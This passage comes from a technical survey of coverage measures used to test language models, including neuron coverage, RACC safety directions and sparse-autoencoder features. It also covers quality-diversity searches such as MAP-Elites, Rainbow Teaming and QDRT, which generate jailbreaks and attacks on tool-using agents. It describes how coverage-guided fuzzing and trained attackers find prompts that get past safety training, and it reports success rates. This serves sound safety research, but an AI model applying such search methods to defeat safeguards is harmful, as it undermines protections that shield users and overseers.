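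A coverage measure that is harder to complete may still be the wrong one to use. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure for testing neural networks at all. When Yuan and colleagues later proposed NLC, they could cite research showing that test sets with higher neuron coverage do not always find more faults.

Kim and colleagues argue that, even in ordinary software, nobody should expect a test set's coverage to match the number of failures it finds. A single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a large set of tests that all pass. Similarly, a test set made up entirely of attacks could find many failures in one small region of a model's behaviour and leave the rest untested. This also weakens the common argument that new coverage measures, including those in DeepGauge, are good because their values rise when a tester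 adds attacks.

### Measures too costly for language models

Two studies have since tried these measures on language models, and both first had to discard the ones that required the most computation. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied jailbreaks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) mostly studied small text changes that cause a model to misclassify a passage.

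Neuron coverage takes little extra computation, because the tester only checks each activation against a threshold and stores one yes or no for each neuron. Other measures need much more computation.

| Measure | Main cost | Study that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | One comparison per neuron for each input | Both |
| Top-k neuron coverage and patterns | Ranking every layer's neurons for each input | Zhou and colleagues |
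| K-multisection and boundary coverage | Finding every neuron's range on the training data | Ren and colleagues |
| TensorFuzz clusters | Comparing each input with a growing set of stored activations | Zhou and colleagues |
| NLC | A covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer | Both |
| Sign-sign coverage | Comparing every pair of inputs | Neither |
| Combinations of several neurons | A record for every group and every on-off state | Neither |

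The number of combinations grows fastest. A layer of 4,000 neurons contains about 10.7 billion groups of three. Each group has eight possible on-off states, so one layer would have about 85 billion units to cover. NLC needs 16 million covariances for the same layer, a large but feasible number.

Measures based on a neuron's normal range are simple once the tester knows the range, but finding it requires running the model on its training data again. Zhou and colleagues ruled these measures out for that reason. They also ruled out surprise coverage, which compares a test's activations with those from the training data. Storing activations for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes, and they estimated that those prompts amounted to only 0.0002% of the training data. Ren and colleagues used the range-based measures with ranges from a much smaller baseline dataset. This makes the measures practical,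 but a neuron can then appear to leave its normal range just because the baseline was too small.

Top-k patterns are practical to compute but too sensitive. Zhou and colleagues found that at high values of k, every new prompt produced a new pattern, so they set k to 1. Even then, 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,500 patterns in the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which combine information from different tokens. A fuzzer that used this measure to decide which prompts to keep would keep nearly all of them.

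### Jailbreaks and coverage

Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and recorded how much coverage rose when they added 500 more prompts of different kinds. One set contained paraphrases of prompts already in the test set, and another contained jailbreaks. In their view, a good measure should barely rise with the paraphrases but rise clearly with the jailbreaks. They used four open models, OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it, and measured activations at the last token of the prompt.

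| Measure, attention layers | Increase from 500 paraphrases | Increase from 500 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.16% | 15.23% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.50% | 17.37% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.02% | 32.99% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | 24.09% | 45.88% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 44.03% |

These are averages over the four models, relative to each model's starting value. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, the ordinary prompts activated 51% of the neurons in the attention layers. The paraphrases raised this to about 53% and the jailbreaks to about 61%. NLC separated the jailbreaks from the paraphrases best on average, but its results varied widely between models. The jailbreaks raised it by 5% on Llama-2 and by 109% on OPT-125M. Zhou and colleagues therefore preferred neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage.

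The choice of layer also matters, as jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 2.96% in MLP layers. Neuron coverage needed a different threshold for each model, from 0.1 for OPT-125M to 50 for Gemma, so a tester can't simply reuse one model's threshold for another.

The reason the jailbreaks raised coverage is less clear. Zhou and colleagues also replaced 500 of the ordinary prompts instead of adding to them, which kept the test set the same size. Replacing them with jailbreaks raised neuron coverage in attention layers by an average of 10.7%, while replacing them with plain harmful requests lowered it by 0.1%. A harmful subject alone therefore doesn't seem to activate more neurons than an ordinary one.

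The jailbreaks may have raised neuron coverage because their templates are unusual text, rather than because they activated neurons involved in unsafe behaviour. The results for individual models support this explanation. Adding jailbreaks raised coverage most in Pythia-12B, by 24%, even though that model has no safety training to bypass. Harmless prompts can also raise neuron coverage, so an increase is weak evidence that a prompt is dangerous.

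The tester measures neuron coverage at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated any of its response. If the tester samples two responses to one prompt and the model refuses once and complies once, coverage is the same both times. Measuring during the response may not solve this, because in the three larger models, jailbreaks and paraphrases became harder to tell apart as the response went on. Measuring at the end of the prompt also avoids the variation from sampling, and the tester doesn't have to wait for a full response.

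### Coverage as a guide to jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues then used neuron coverage to guide a small search on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They began with five jailbreaks and had GPT-4 write ten new versions in each of five rounds. The guided search used the version that increased coverage most as its next seed, while the comparison search picked a version at random. Each search produced 250 prompts, which implies ten versions of each seed per round.

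| Round | Successes with coverage | Successes with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 |

The paper leaves unclear whether these are running totals, but the guided search had a much higher success rate either way. If they are running totals, the guided search succeeded with 13% of its prompts and the random search with 5%. If each row counts a separate round, the rates are 37% and 12%.

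Some of the lead is probably luck. The guided search was already ahead by 6 to 2 in the first round, before coverage had influenced which seeds GPT-4 rewrote. The effective sample is also smaller than 250, because all the prompts in each search descend from five originals. One good rewrite in an early round could account for many of the later successes.

A larger experiment might confirm the advantage without showing that coverage helped the search explore. Jailbreaks raise neuron coverage, so choosing the version with the highest coverage may just select the one that looks most like a jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary prompts using a classifier given only the number of active neurons in each attention layer. Its average accuracy was between 92% and 95% on three models, including OPT-125M, which also has no safety training.

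Used this way, neuron coverage would predict success, like the refusal score in TriageFuzz, and could help the fuzzer choose among refused prompts. But a search that follows such a prediction would tend to concentrate on the kinds of jailbreak that raise coverage most, whereas AFL uses coverage to spread its effort over different parts of a program. To tell whether coverage concentrates the search or spreads it, a tester would have to count how many kinds of jailbreak each search found, but Zhou and colleagues counted only successes.

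### Small text changes and coverage

Ren and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two versions of each with small changes, such as a misspelled word or a synonym. The model's answer stayed the same for the noisy version and changed for the erroneous one. If coverage reflects errors, the erroneous texts should increase coverage clearly more than the noisy texts do.

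They added only 0.32% more (0.28% according to a calculation elsewhere in the paper). Harmless misspellings and synonyms could therefore have added most of the coverage that the erroneous texts did. On Llama-2, adding erroneous texts even lowered NLC, for the same reason that adding prompt B did in the four-neuron example.

The average covers 33 combinations of measure, setting and model type, and the results vary somewhat among them. In several, the original texts had already activated nearly every neuron. For neuron coverage, the difference between noisy and erroneous texts was largest in decoder-only models, the type that most chatbots use. With a threshold of 0.75, noisy texts added 1.9 percentage points of coverage in these models and erroneous texts added 4.1. In encoder-only models such as BERT, which read text but don't generate it, the figures were 2.4 and 2.6.

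The measures did much better at detecting variety. In one test, Ren and colleagues compared a set of different texts with sets made by slightly altering a few texts many times. The measures ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Most failures involved NLC or a low threshold for neuron coverage.

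The expected order is an assumption. Yuan and colleagues used the same design with images, and Kim and colleagues objected that many altered copies of a few images may be varied for a network even if they look alike to a person. Another test by Ren and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing 2,500 texts from one category with 5,000 from the same category and 5,000 from two categories. The measures gave the expected order in 30 of 33 configurations. In Llama-2, with a threshold of 0.75, doubling the number of texts from one category raised neuron coverage from 33.9% to 34.7%, while using 5,000 texts from two categories raised it to 37.1%.

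### A coverage-guided search on text

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer with AFL's retention rule. It starts with 1,000 texts and mutates them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. It counts a wrong answer from the model as a crash. The table shows how many of 10,000 mutants caused errors in the classification tasks.

| Rule for keeping mutants | Errors in 10,000 mutants |
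|---|---|
| None, random mutation | 1,589 |
| New neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| New boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| New strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| New coverage on any of the three | 2,045 |

The paper reports the benefit of guidance as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. The results support the first figure, since random mutation caused errors in 15.89% of cases and the combined rule in 20.45%, a difference of 4.56 percentage points. No comparison in the results gives the 3.35% figure.

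Ren and colleagues call this a slight improvement, although it means 29% more errors from the same number of mutants. Neuron coverage on its own added only 15 errors, which is well within what chance could produce.

Even the larger gain may come from repeated mutation rather than coverage. The random method seems to have mutated only the original texts, while the guided fuzzer could mutate its own mutants. A text changed several times is more likely to confuse a classifier, whatever rule kept it in the pool. The combined rule probably kept the most mutants, because an increase in any of the three measures was enough, so it would have benefited most. A fairer comparison would let the random method keep mutants at the same rate.

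### How both studies can be right

The headline figures exaggerate the gap between the studies. The 15.23% from Zhou and colleagues is the full increase from adding jailbreaks, relative to the starting coverage. The 0.32% from Ren and colleagues is only the difference between erroneous and noisy texts. Subtracting the control in both studies and using percentage points makes the results more comparable. On this basis, jailbreaks added an average of 5.7 points more neuron coverage than paraphrases in attention layers, while erroneous texts added 2.2 points more than noisy texts in decoder-only models with a threshold of 0.75.

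The remaining difference has several plausible causes. A jailbreak template can add whole paragraphs of unusual instructions, while a misspelling leaves almost all of a text unchanged. Ren and colleagues say that attacks through meaningful instructions differ fundamentally from the small changes they studied. They averaged each neuron's activation over all tokens, which would dilute the effect of one altered word, whereas Zhou and colleagues used only the last token of the prompt.

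The controls also test different things. Noisy and erroneous texts contain the same kinds of changes and differ mainly in whether the model made a mistake. Paraphrases and jailbreaks differ in subject, style and purpose as well as in the model's response. It is therefore consistent for neuron coverage to rise a lot for unfamiliar kinds of text but very little when a familiar kind causes a failure. This would also explain why the measures in Ren and colleagues' study tracked variety much better than errors.

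An experiment could test this explanation by building jailbreak prompts from the same templates and comparing the neuron coverage added by those the model answered with that added by those it refused. If both groups added about the same coverage, neuron coverage would measure how unusual a prompt is. A fuzzer could then use it to keep its seeds varied, but not to estimate how close a refused prompt came to working. If the successful prompts added clearly more, a fuzzer could use neuron coverage as a reward.

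## Safety-related internal features as coverage

Neuron coverage counts every neuron equally, including the many that respond to grammar, subject or tone. Wei and colleagues proposed counting only a small set of internal directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that relate to harmful requests. They designed their measures, RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria), so that coverage would rise clearly when a tester adds successful jailbreaks but barely rise when the tester adds paraphrases or harmless prompts.

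### How RACC finds its directions

1. The tester collects 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of a safety benchmark. This is the calibration set.
2. The model reads each prompt, and the tester records the hidden states in layers 15 to 18 of 32. A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer passes to the next.
3. In each layer, principal component analysis (PCA) treats the 100 hidden states as points in space and finds the direction along which they are most spread out. It then finds the next most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to 64 directions.
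4. For a new prompt x, RACC subtracts the calibration average μ from the hidden state h(x) and measures how far the result lies along each direction v:

```
score_j(x) = v_j · ( h(x) − μ )
```

The tester calculates coverage in each layer from these scores and averages the four results. Like neuron coverage, this needs only the prompt, not a response.

Because all 100 calibration prompts are harmful, PCA finds how harmful prompts differ from one another rather than how they differ from harmless ones. On Vicuna-7B, the highest-scoring prompts on five of the leading directions were about deception, workplace harassment, sex, weapons and self-harm. The directions therefore seem to reflect a prompt's subject at least as much as its harmfulness.

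### The six criteria

RACC turns the scores into six kinds of coverage, each a share of some fixed set.

| Criterion | Units that the tests can cover |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions on which some prompt scores above 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Score ranges, ten for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | 32 groups of similar calibration prompts, covered when a test prompt falls into one |
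| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions on which the same prompt scores above 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | The same 32 groups, covered when a test prompt is nearest to one but more than 8 units from its centre |

The first three adapt neuron-level measures to directions. For the first and fifth, the formulas are

```
single-direction coverage = directions with score > 5 on at least one prompt / 64
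pairwise coverage         = pairs with both scores > 2.5 on the same prompt / 2,016
```

since 64 directions form 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. Suppose there are only three directions, and two prompts have these scores:

| Prompt | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Prompt A covers direction 1, and prompt B covers direction 3. Direction 2 never scores above 4, so single-direction coverage is 2 out of 3. A also covers the pair 1 and 2, and B covers the pair 2 and 3. No prompt covers the pair 1 and 3, so pairwise coverage is also 2 out of 3. A mutant that scored 3, 0 and 3 on the three directions would cover that missing pair but add nothing to single-direction coverage. A fuzzer with AFL's retention rule would therefore keep the mutant under the pairwise measure and discard it under the single-direction measure.

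Fixed thresholds cause the same problem here as for neuron coverage. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the starting set of SorryBench prompts already covered 99% of the directions and nearly every pair, so neither measure could rise enough to guide a search. Wei and colleagues also offer a version that sets its thresholds from the calibration scores, but report results for it only on Vicuna-7B.

### What raises RACC and what does not

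Wei and colleagues tested RACC on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2.5-7B. They drew harmful requests from SorryBench, which has 44 categories, and the toxic part of ORBench, which has 10. They added an equal number of prompts of one kind to each starting set and recorded the relative increase in coverage. The table compares the average of RACC's six criteria with the average of five neuron-level criteria.

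| Added prompts | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, ORBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.75% | 5.82% | 7.90% | 11.02% |
| Paraphrases | 7.77% | 1.74% | 21.65% | 6.74% |
| Harmless instructions | 21.56% | 0.76% | 43.26% | 2.68% |
| Successful attacks | 9.60% | 7.67% | 12.89% | 17.89% |

RACC's main advantage is that it is insensitive to harmless prompts, which would fill the pool of a fuzzer guided by the neuron-level average. Its advantage on attacks is smaller, and on SorryBench the attacks raised the neuron-level average more than they raised RACC. A fairer comparison is how much more the attacks added than ordinary harmful requests did. By that measure, RACC leads by 1.9 points to 0.9 on SorryBench and by 6.9 to 5.0 on ORBench.

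The neuron-level average is also a weak baseline. It includes neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 on all three models, although Zhou and colleagues had needed a different threshold for each. At 0.25, neuron coverage started at 99% or more, so it could hardly rise whatever the tester added. Most of the change in the average came from oversensitive measures such as top-k patterns.

The harmless prompts were also an easy test, because they came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and mostly had nothing to do with the subjects in the calibration set. In a case study on Vicuna-7B, the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It scored above the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs, or 14% of the total. The question is harmless, but the benchmark included it among its toxic prompts. Harmless prompts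 on sensitive subjects would better test whether RACC distinguishes harm from subject matter.

Attacks do not always raise coverage more than ordinary requests. On SorryBench, single-direction coverage rose by an average of 5.01% with attacks and 5.18% with more harmful requests. This is due to Vicuna-7B, where the increases were 4.59% and 9.51%. In the experiments that vary RACC's settings, all on Vicuna-7B, attacks added less coverage than ordinary requests in 29 of 36 comparisons and more in only 4. These comparisons cover both benchmarks and the six criteria, with three fixed settings for each criterion. Wei and colleagues nevertheless write that attacks consistently raised coverage more in these experiments. With the default settings, attacks raised single-direction coverage on SorryBench by 4.59% in the main experiment but not at all in the settings experiment. The choice of prompts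 evidently matters a lot, and small differences between the averages are not very reliable.

As with neuron coverage, the case for using RACC to keep a seed pool varied is stronger than the case for using it to predict which prompts will succeed. Wei and colleagues kept the test set at 100 ORBench prompts and increased the number of harm categories from two to ten. RACC's average rose by 52%, and the neuron-level average rose by 1%.

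### Ranking prompts by added coverage

Two more experiments used coverage to choose among existing prompts. In the first, half the candidates were paraphrases or harmless instructions, and the aim was to pick out the rest. In the second, 70% of the candidates were failed attacks, and the aim was to find the successful attacks and as many harm categories as possible. In both, the program grouped candidates into batches and ranked them by how much coverage each batch would add. The table shows what it had found after choosing half the batches, averaged over the three models.

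| Found at the halfway point | Neuron-level average | RACC average |
|---|---|---|
| Valid prompts, SorryBench | 25% | 70% |
| Valid prompts, ORBench | 38% | 67% |
| Successful attacks, SorryBench | 89 | 110 |
| Harm categories, SorryBench | 33 | 37 |

Picking batches at random would have found about 50% of the valid prompts. Ranking by neuron-level coverage did worse than random because it ranked the harmless text higher. RACC found 24% more successful attacks than the neuron-level ranking. This may be partly because each batch held prompts from a single category, so a ranking that spreads over categories also reaches the easy categories early.

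Neither experiment is a fuzzing loop, because all the prompts existed beforehand and those selected by the ranking were not mutated. Whether a search would find more failures by keeping the mutants that raise RACC remains untested.

### Sparse autoencoders

With 100 calibration prompts, PCA can find at most 99 directions. A sparse autoencoder can supply tens of thousands. It is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations with a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, write it as

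```
z    = ReLU( x W )
x'   = z Wᵀ
loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)
```

Here x is the list of activations, z is the much longer list of features, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features. Training reduces both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total feature activity, so most features stay at zero on any given text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of autoencoders for the Qwen models, includes one that turns the 4,096 activations in a layer of Qwen3-8B into about 65,000 features and keeps only the 50 largest for each token.

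A sparse feature is more like an edge in a program than a neuron is. Most neurons and PCA directions are nonzero on every prompt, but a sparse feature is usually off, so a prompt that switches it on differs from most others.

Li and colleagues used these features to measure the variety of training data. A language model first picks out the features that matter for a task. The tester then takes a large sample of text from the task, called the anchor set, and calculates

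```
feature activation coverage = relevant features active in the new data
                              / relevant features active in the anchor set
```

A feature counts as active if its highest value anywhere in a text exceeds a threshold. Suppose five features are relevant, the anchor set activates the first four, and the new data activate the first two. Coverage is 2/4, or 50%, and features 3 and 4 are missing. For each missing feature, a language model writes candidate texts from a description of the feature. The program scores them with the autoencoder, shows the language model one strong and one weak example, and prompts it for more. It then keeps the texts that activate the feature most.

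In Li and colleagues' experiments, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training. With 2,000 generated examples, they matched the results of a method that used 300,000. This is good evidence that the features capture something useful about variety, but it concerns what a model learns from a text, and a text can teach a model a lot without exposing any failure.

*Qwen-Scope* applies a similar procedure to safety. It uses a language model to rate which features are relevant to safety, finds the ones that existing safety data never activates, and generates prompts for them. It keeps a prompt only if the prompt activates its target feature. The resulting set covered 99.74% of the targets, but a high figure is expected because the same test was used to select the prompts and to measure coverage.

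They then trained Qwen3-8B on 4,000 of these examples together with 4,000 ordinary safety examples. Safety accuracy was 77.75%, compared with 72% when the generated half ignored the features. All of that gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Attacks succeeded more often with the feature-based data, 24% of the time compared with 20%. Covering nearly every safety feature did not make the model harder to attack, and the developers caution that feature coverage is only a proxy for behaviour.

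### From training data to fuzzing feedback

A fuzzer could apply the same idea by keeping any mutant that activates a relevant feature no earlier prompt has activated. The tester would need an autoencoder for the model under test and a list of relevant features. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, estimate the extra computation at about one projection in a single layer, a small fraction of what the model does to read the text.

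The measure would need some changes for fuzzing. Li and colleagues generate texts only for features that the anchor set contains, so in the example above they would never generate one for feature 5. A fuzzer should use the whole list of relevant features, because a mutant that activated feature 5 would be the kind of result a fuzzer is meant to find.

The harmful question also complicates measurement, because it stays the same while the template around it changes. The question alone will activate many safety features, so the first mutant would get credit for all of them and later mutants for almost none. To measure what the templates add, the tester would have to run each question without a template and exclude the features it activates.

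Coverage also counts only features that switch on. A model may fail because a feature that normally responds to harmful requests stays off, and coverage would not record this as new. The tester could instead record several levels of activity for each feature, including zero, much as AFL groups counts into buckets. An unusually weak response would then also count as new.

No published fuzzer seems to use autoencoder features as coverage in this way. The nearest attempt is NeuronFuzz, by Xu and colleagues, which guides its search with safety-related neurons but combines them into one score and does not track which neurons earlier prompts have reached. *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) uses autoencoder features to produce adversarial text, but it treats them as targets to alter rather than as coverage.

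### Harms outside the calibration set

Directions learned from known harms may miss the unknown harms that a fuzzer most needs to find. RACC's main results cannot show whether this happens, because the calibration and test prompts came from the same benchmarks and categories.

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two of ORBench's ten categories and then measured three test sets of 100 prompts, each drawn from two categories. RACC's average was 10% lower for the test set that shared one category with the calibration set, and 25% lower for the one that shared none, than for the one that shared both. Wei and colleagues take this to confirm that RACC measures the concepts it was built to measure. It also means that a fuzzer using RACC would give less credit to prompts about harms outside the calibration set, although in this experiment such prompts still got about three quarters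 as much.

However, a retention rule depends on what a prompt adds to an existing pool. A better experiment would calibrate on nine categories, fill the pool with prompts from them, and then add prompts from the tenth. If the prompts from the tenth raised coverage no more than further prompts from the first nine, there would be no reason to keep them.

RACC may miss new kinds of harm because it measures only 64 directions in the hidden state. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, that leaves 4,032 other directions that it does not measure. If a new kind of harm changes the hidden state only along those, its scores on all 64 directions stay near zero. Cluster boundary coverage is supposed to reward unusual prompts, but it would not help here because it measures distance using the same 64 scores.

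A larger calibration set helps up to a point. On Vicuna-7B with SorryBench, 10 calibration prompts were too few, and attacks raised RACC's average by less than ordinary requests did (0.7% against 1.7%). With 20 prompts, attacks raised it by slightly more than ordinary requests did, and with 100 the increases were 10.2% for attacks and 5.8% for ordinary requests. Adding prompts represents the harms the tester included in more detail, but it doesn't cover harms the tester overlooked.

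Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a model's activations, can generalize poorly. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data, apparently because they had learned superficial patterns. RACC has an easier task because it only has to detect differences between prompts, not classify them. But it also relies on what a limited sample of harmful prompts happens to have in common.

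Autoencoders reduce the problem because they learn from general text rather than a list of harms. When Bohacek and colleagues ran ten benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, they found 314 features that the benchmarks left essentially untested. Many concerned legal matters or the model's own role and instructions, subjects that nobody had to list beforehand. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find gaps only in concepts the autoencoder represents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that autoencoders recover a concept less reliably if it was absent or very rare in their training data.

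Selecting only the relevant features further limits what coverage can measure. A language model that picks them by their descriptions will leave out any feature whose connection with safety is not obvious. Choosing them from examples has a similar limit. *Qwen-Scope* selected features that were active more often on toxic English text than on clean text. These features worked well on Russian and French, but much less well on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

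A tester could count all 65,000 features instead of selecting some, but harmless changes of subject would then count as new coverage, the same problem that made the neuron-level measures unhelpful. A fixed list of behaviour categories has the same weakness as a fixed list of directions.

A fuzzer could also revise the list during the search. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains a model to find prompt injections, keeps a dictionary of attack strategies, updates it repeatedly, and rewards attacks that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. A fuzzer using RACC could similarly repeat the PCA each time it collected enough new successful attacks. This would help it explore around a new kind of failure once it had found one example, but it would still need another way to find that first example.

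### Access to the model

RACC and autoencoder coverage both need the model's hidden states, so only its developer or someone running an open model can use them. Wei and colleagues tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and leave open whether the results hold for much larger ones. On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, attacks raised RACC's average on ORBench by 5.14% and ordinary requests raised it by 5.04%, so the difference between attacks and ordinary requests had almost disappeared.

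An outside tester could measure coverage on an open surrogate and send the closed model only the prompts that reach new features. Li and colleagues found features shared by the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, which provides some support for this approach. But the coverage figure would apply only to the surrogate. A prompt that reaches a new feature there may do nothing new in the closed model, and the tester could not inspect the closed model's internals to check.

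## Behaviour categories as coverage

A tester who cannot see a model's activations can still measure coverage by sorting tests into categories and counting the categories reached. If each category combines a kind of harm with a way of asking, a request about fraud made through role play and one written with deliberate misspellings count as two units of coverage. Several published searches use an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the best input for each combination in a grid called an archive.

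### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites for problems such as designing robots. The algorithm looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight, whereas an ordinary search might look only for the fastest robot overall.

1. The algorithm makes some random solutions and puts each into the cell that matches its features.
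2. It picks a filled cell at random and mutates the solution stored there.
3. It measures the mutant's performance and its features, which determine its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, the mutant fills it. Otherwise the better of the two solutions stays.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

In a search for attacks, each solution is a prompt, and its performance is how harmful the target model's response is. In some of these searches, a language model makes the mutant by rewriting the stored prompt to fit a target cell chosen in advance.

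Suppose a grid has three kinds of harm and three attack styles, and a judge scores each response from 0 (safe) to 1 (clearly harmful). After a few rounds, the archive holds prompts with these scores:

| | Role play | Misspellings | Hypothetical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.8 | empty | 0.3 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.1 | empty |
| Hate | empty | 0.6 | empty |

The search picks the role-play fraud prompt as the parent and the cell for privacy with role play as the target. A language model rewrites the parent so that it asks for private information, and the response scores 0.5. The prompt already in the target cell scored 0.2, so the new one replaces it. If the target had been the empty cell for hate with role play, the search would have kept the new prompt whatever its score.

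Two numbers describe the archive:

```
coverage = filled cells / all cells
QD-score = sum of the scores in the filled cells
```

QD stands for quality-diversity, the family of algorithms that includes MAP-Elites. Before this iteration, coverage was 5/9, or 56%, and the QD-score was 2.0. The replacement raised the QD-score to 2.3 and left coverage unchanged. A prompt scoring 0.1 in an empty cell would instead have raised coverage to 67% and the QD-score to 2.1.

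The rule for empty cells works like AFL's retention rule, since a prompt only has to be new to be kept. The rule for filled cells resembles AFL's choice of favoured seeds, but it compares prompts by harmfulness instead of speed and size.

Replacement only works if the scores differ. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, ran MAP-Elites with a simple judge that gave ambiguous responses a score of 0.4. No attack strategy scored above 0.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the search had nothing to steer it towards stronger attacks.

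Mitra's search filled 36 of 216 cells, but some of the others may have been impossible to fill. Mouret and Clune exclude impossible cells by defining coverage as a share of only the cells that some solution could fill. Testers of language models rarely know which cells can be filled and usually divide by the total number of cells.

The solution stored in one cell can also help the search reach other cells. In Mouret and Clune's preliminary experiments on small neural networks, the ancestors of good solutions often came from distant parts of the grid. MAP-Elites filled more cells than any other method tested. Random sampling came second, ahead of an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance, probably because that algorithm kept mutating its few best solutions.

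### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its main grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles. Each iteration picks a parent prompt from the archive at random and a different cell as the target, favouring cells whose prompts are still weak. A language model rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the target's risk category and then its attack style. The search discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.

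The model under test then answers the new prompt. A judge compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the target cell, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe response stays. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because judges agree with people more often when comparing, and because no later prompt can improve on one that already has the highest possible score.

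Choosing the cell first avoids relying on a classifier that might misplace the prompt. It also makes the language model attempt categories that it might otherwise neglect. Later papers sometimes describe the method differently. Mitra, for example, writes that the method searches a learned embedding space, but its categories come from fixed written lists.

After 2,000 iterations, the archive was full, with one prompt in each of its 100 cells. With GPT-4 as the judge, about 92% of the prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% drew them from two less guarded models. The 92% is therefore also the share of cells with a successful attack.

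Two simpler versions did worse. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other mutated each prompt only within its own cell. Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, using a grid of topic, question word and length. Mutating stored questions filled 97% of that grid, while writing each question from scratch filled 90%.

A full grid can still contain little variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check on similar wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found prompts that worked for several categories and put near-copies of them in many cells. The check discarded about 24% of mutants, but it compares each mutant only with its parent, so similar prompts with different ancestors may still end up in different cells.

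### Training attackers to cover the grid

Instead of mutating stored prompts, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train four small language models to write attacks. Their method, QDRT, uses 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which make 154 cells. Each attacker specialises in some of the styles and receives the reward

```
reward = P(requested category) × P(requested style) × harmfulness
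```

averaged over responses. The two probabilities come from judges that classify the attack. If both probabilities and the harmfulness are 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If the prompt is equally harmful but the judge gives the requested style a probability of only 0.1, the reward is 0.08. An attacker therefore can't earn much by repeating one successful style under different names.

The table shows coverage, then QD-score, on three models. GFlowNets is a training method for sampling prompts in proportion to their reward, without using the grid.

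| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, QDRT filled about 148 cells with an average score of 0.69, and GFlowNets filled about 114 with an average of 0.70. QDRT had the higher QD-score there because it filled more cells, as its attacks were no more harmful on average.

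Rainbow Teaming's low coverage is surprising because the method aims a prompt at each cell. But in this comparison, judges assigned the prompts to cells afterwards, so a prompt written for one cell could count towards another. Wang and colleagues also ran the method on a different grid and with different starting data, so misplaced prompts may explain only part of the gap.

QDRT had another advantage, because the same judges shaped its reward and measured its coverage. To check whether it had only learned to score well with one judge, Wang and colleagues relabelled the attack styles with a different model. On Llama-3.1-8B, QDRT's score fell to 96.2 and GFlowNets' fell to 71.7, so QDRT kept its lead. The risk categories and harmfulness scores still came from the original judge.

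### Agents that call tools

*T-MAP* (2026) uses an 8-by-8 grid of risk categories and attack styles to test agents that can send messages, run code or change files. The judge rates each run on four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls failed, it completed part of the harmful task, or it completed the whole task. A prompt that reaches a higher level replaces the stored one, so the search can build on partial progress.

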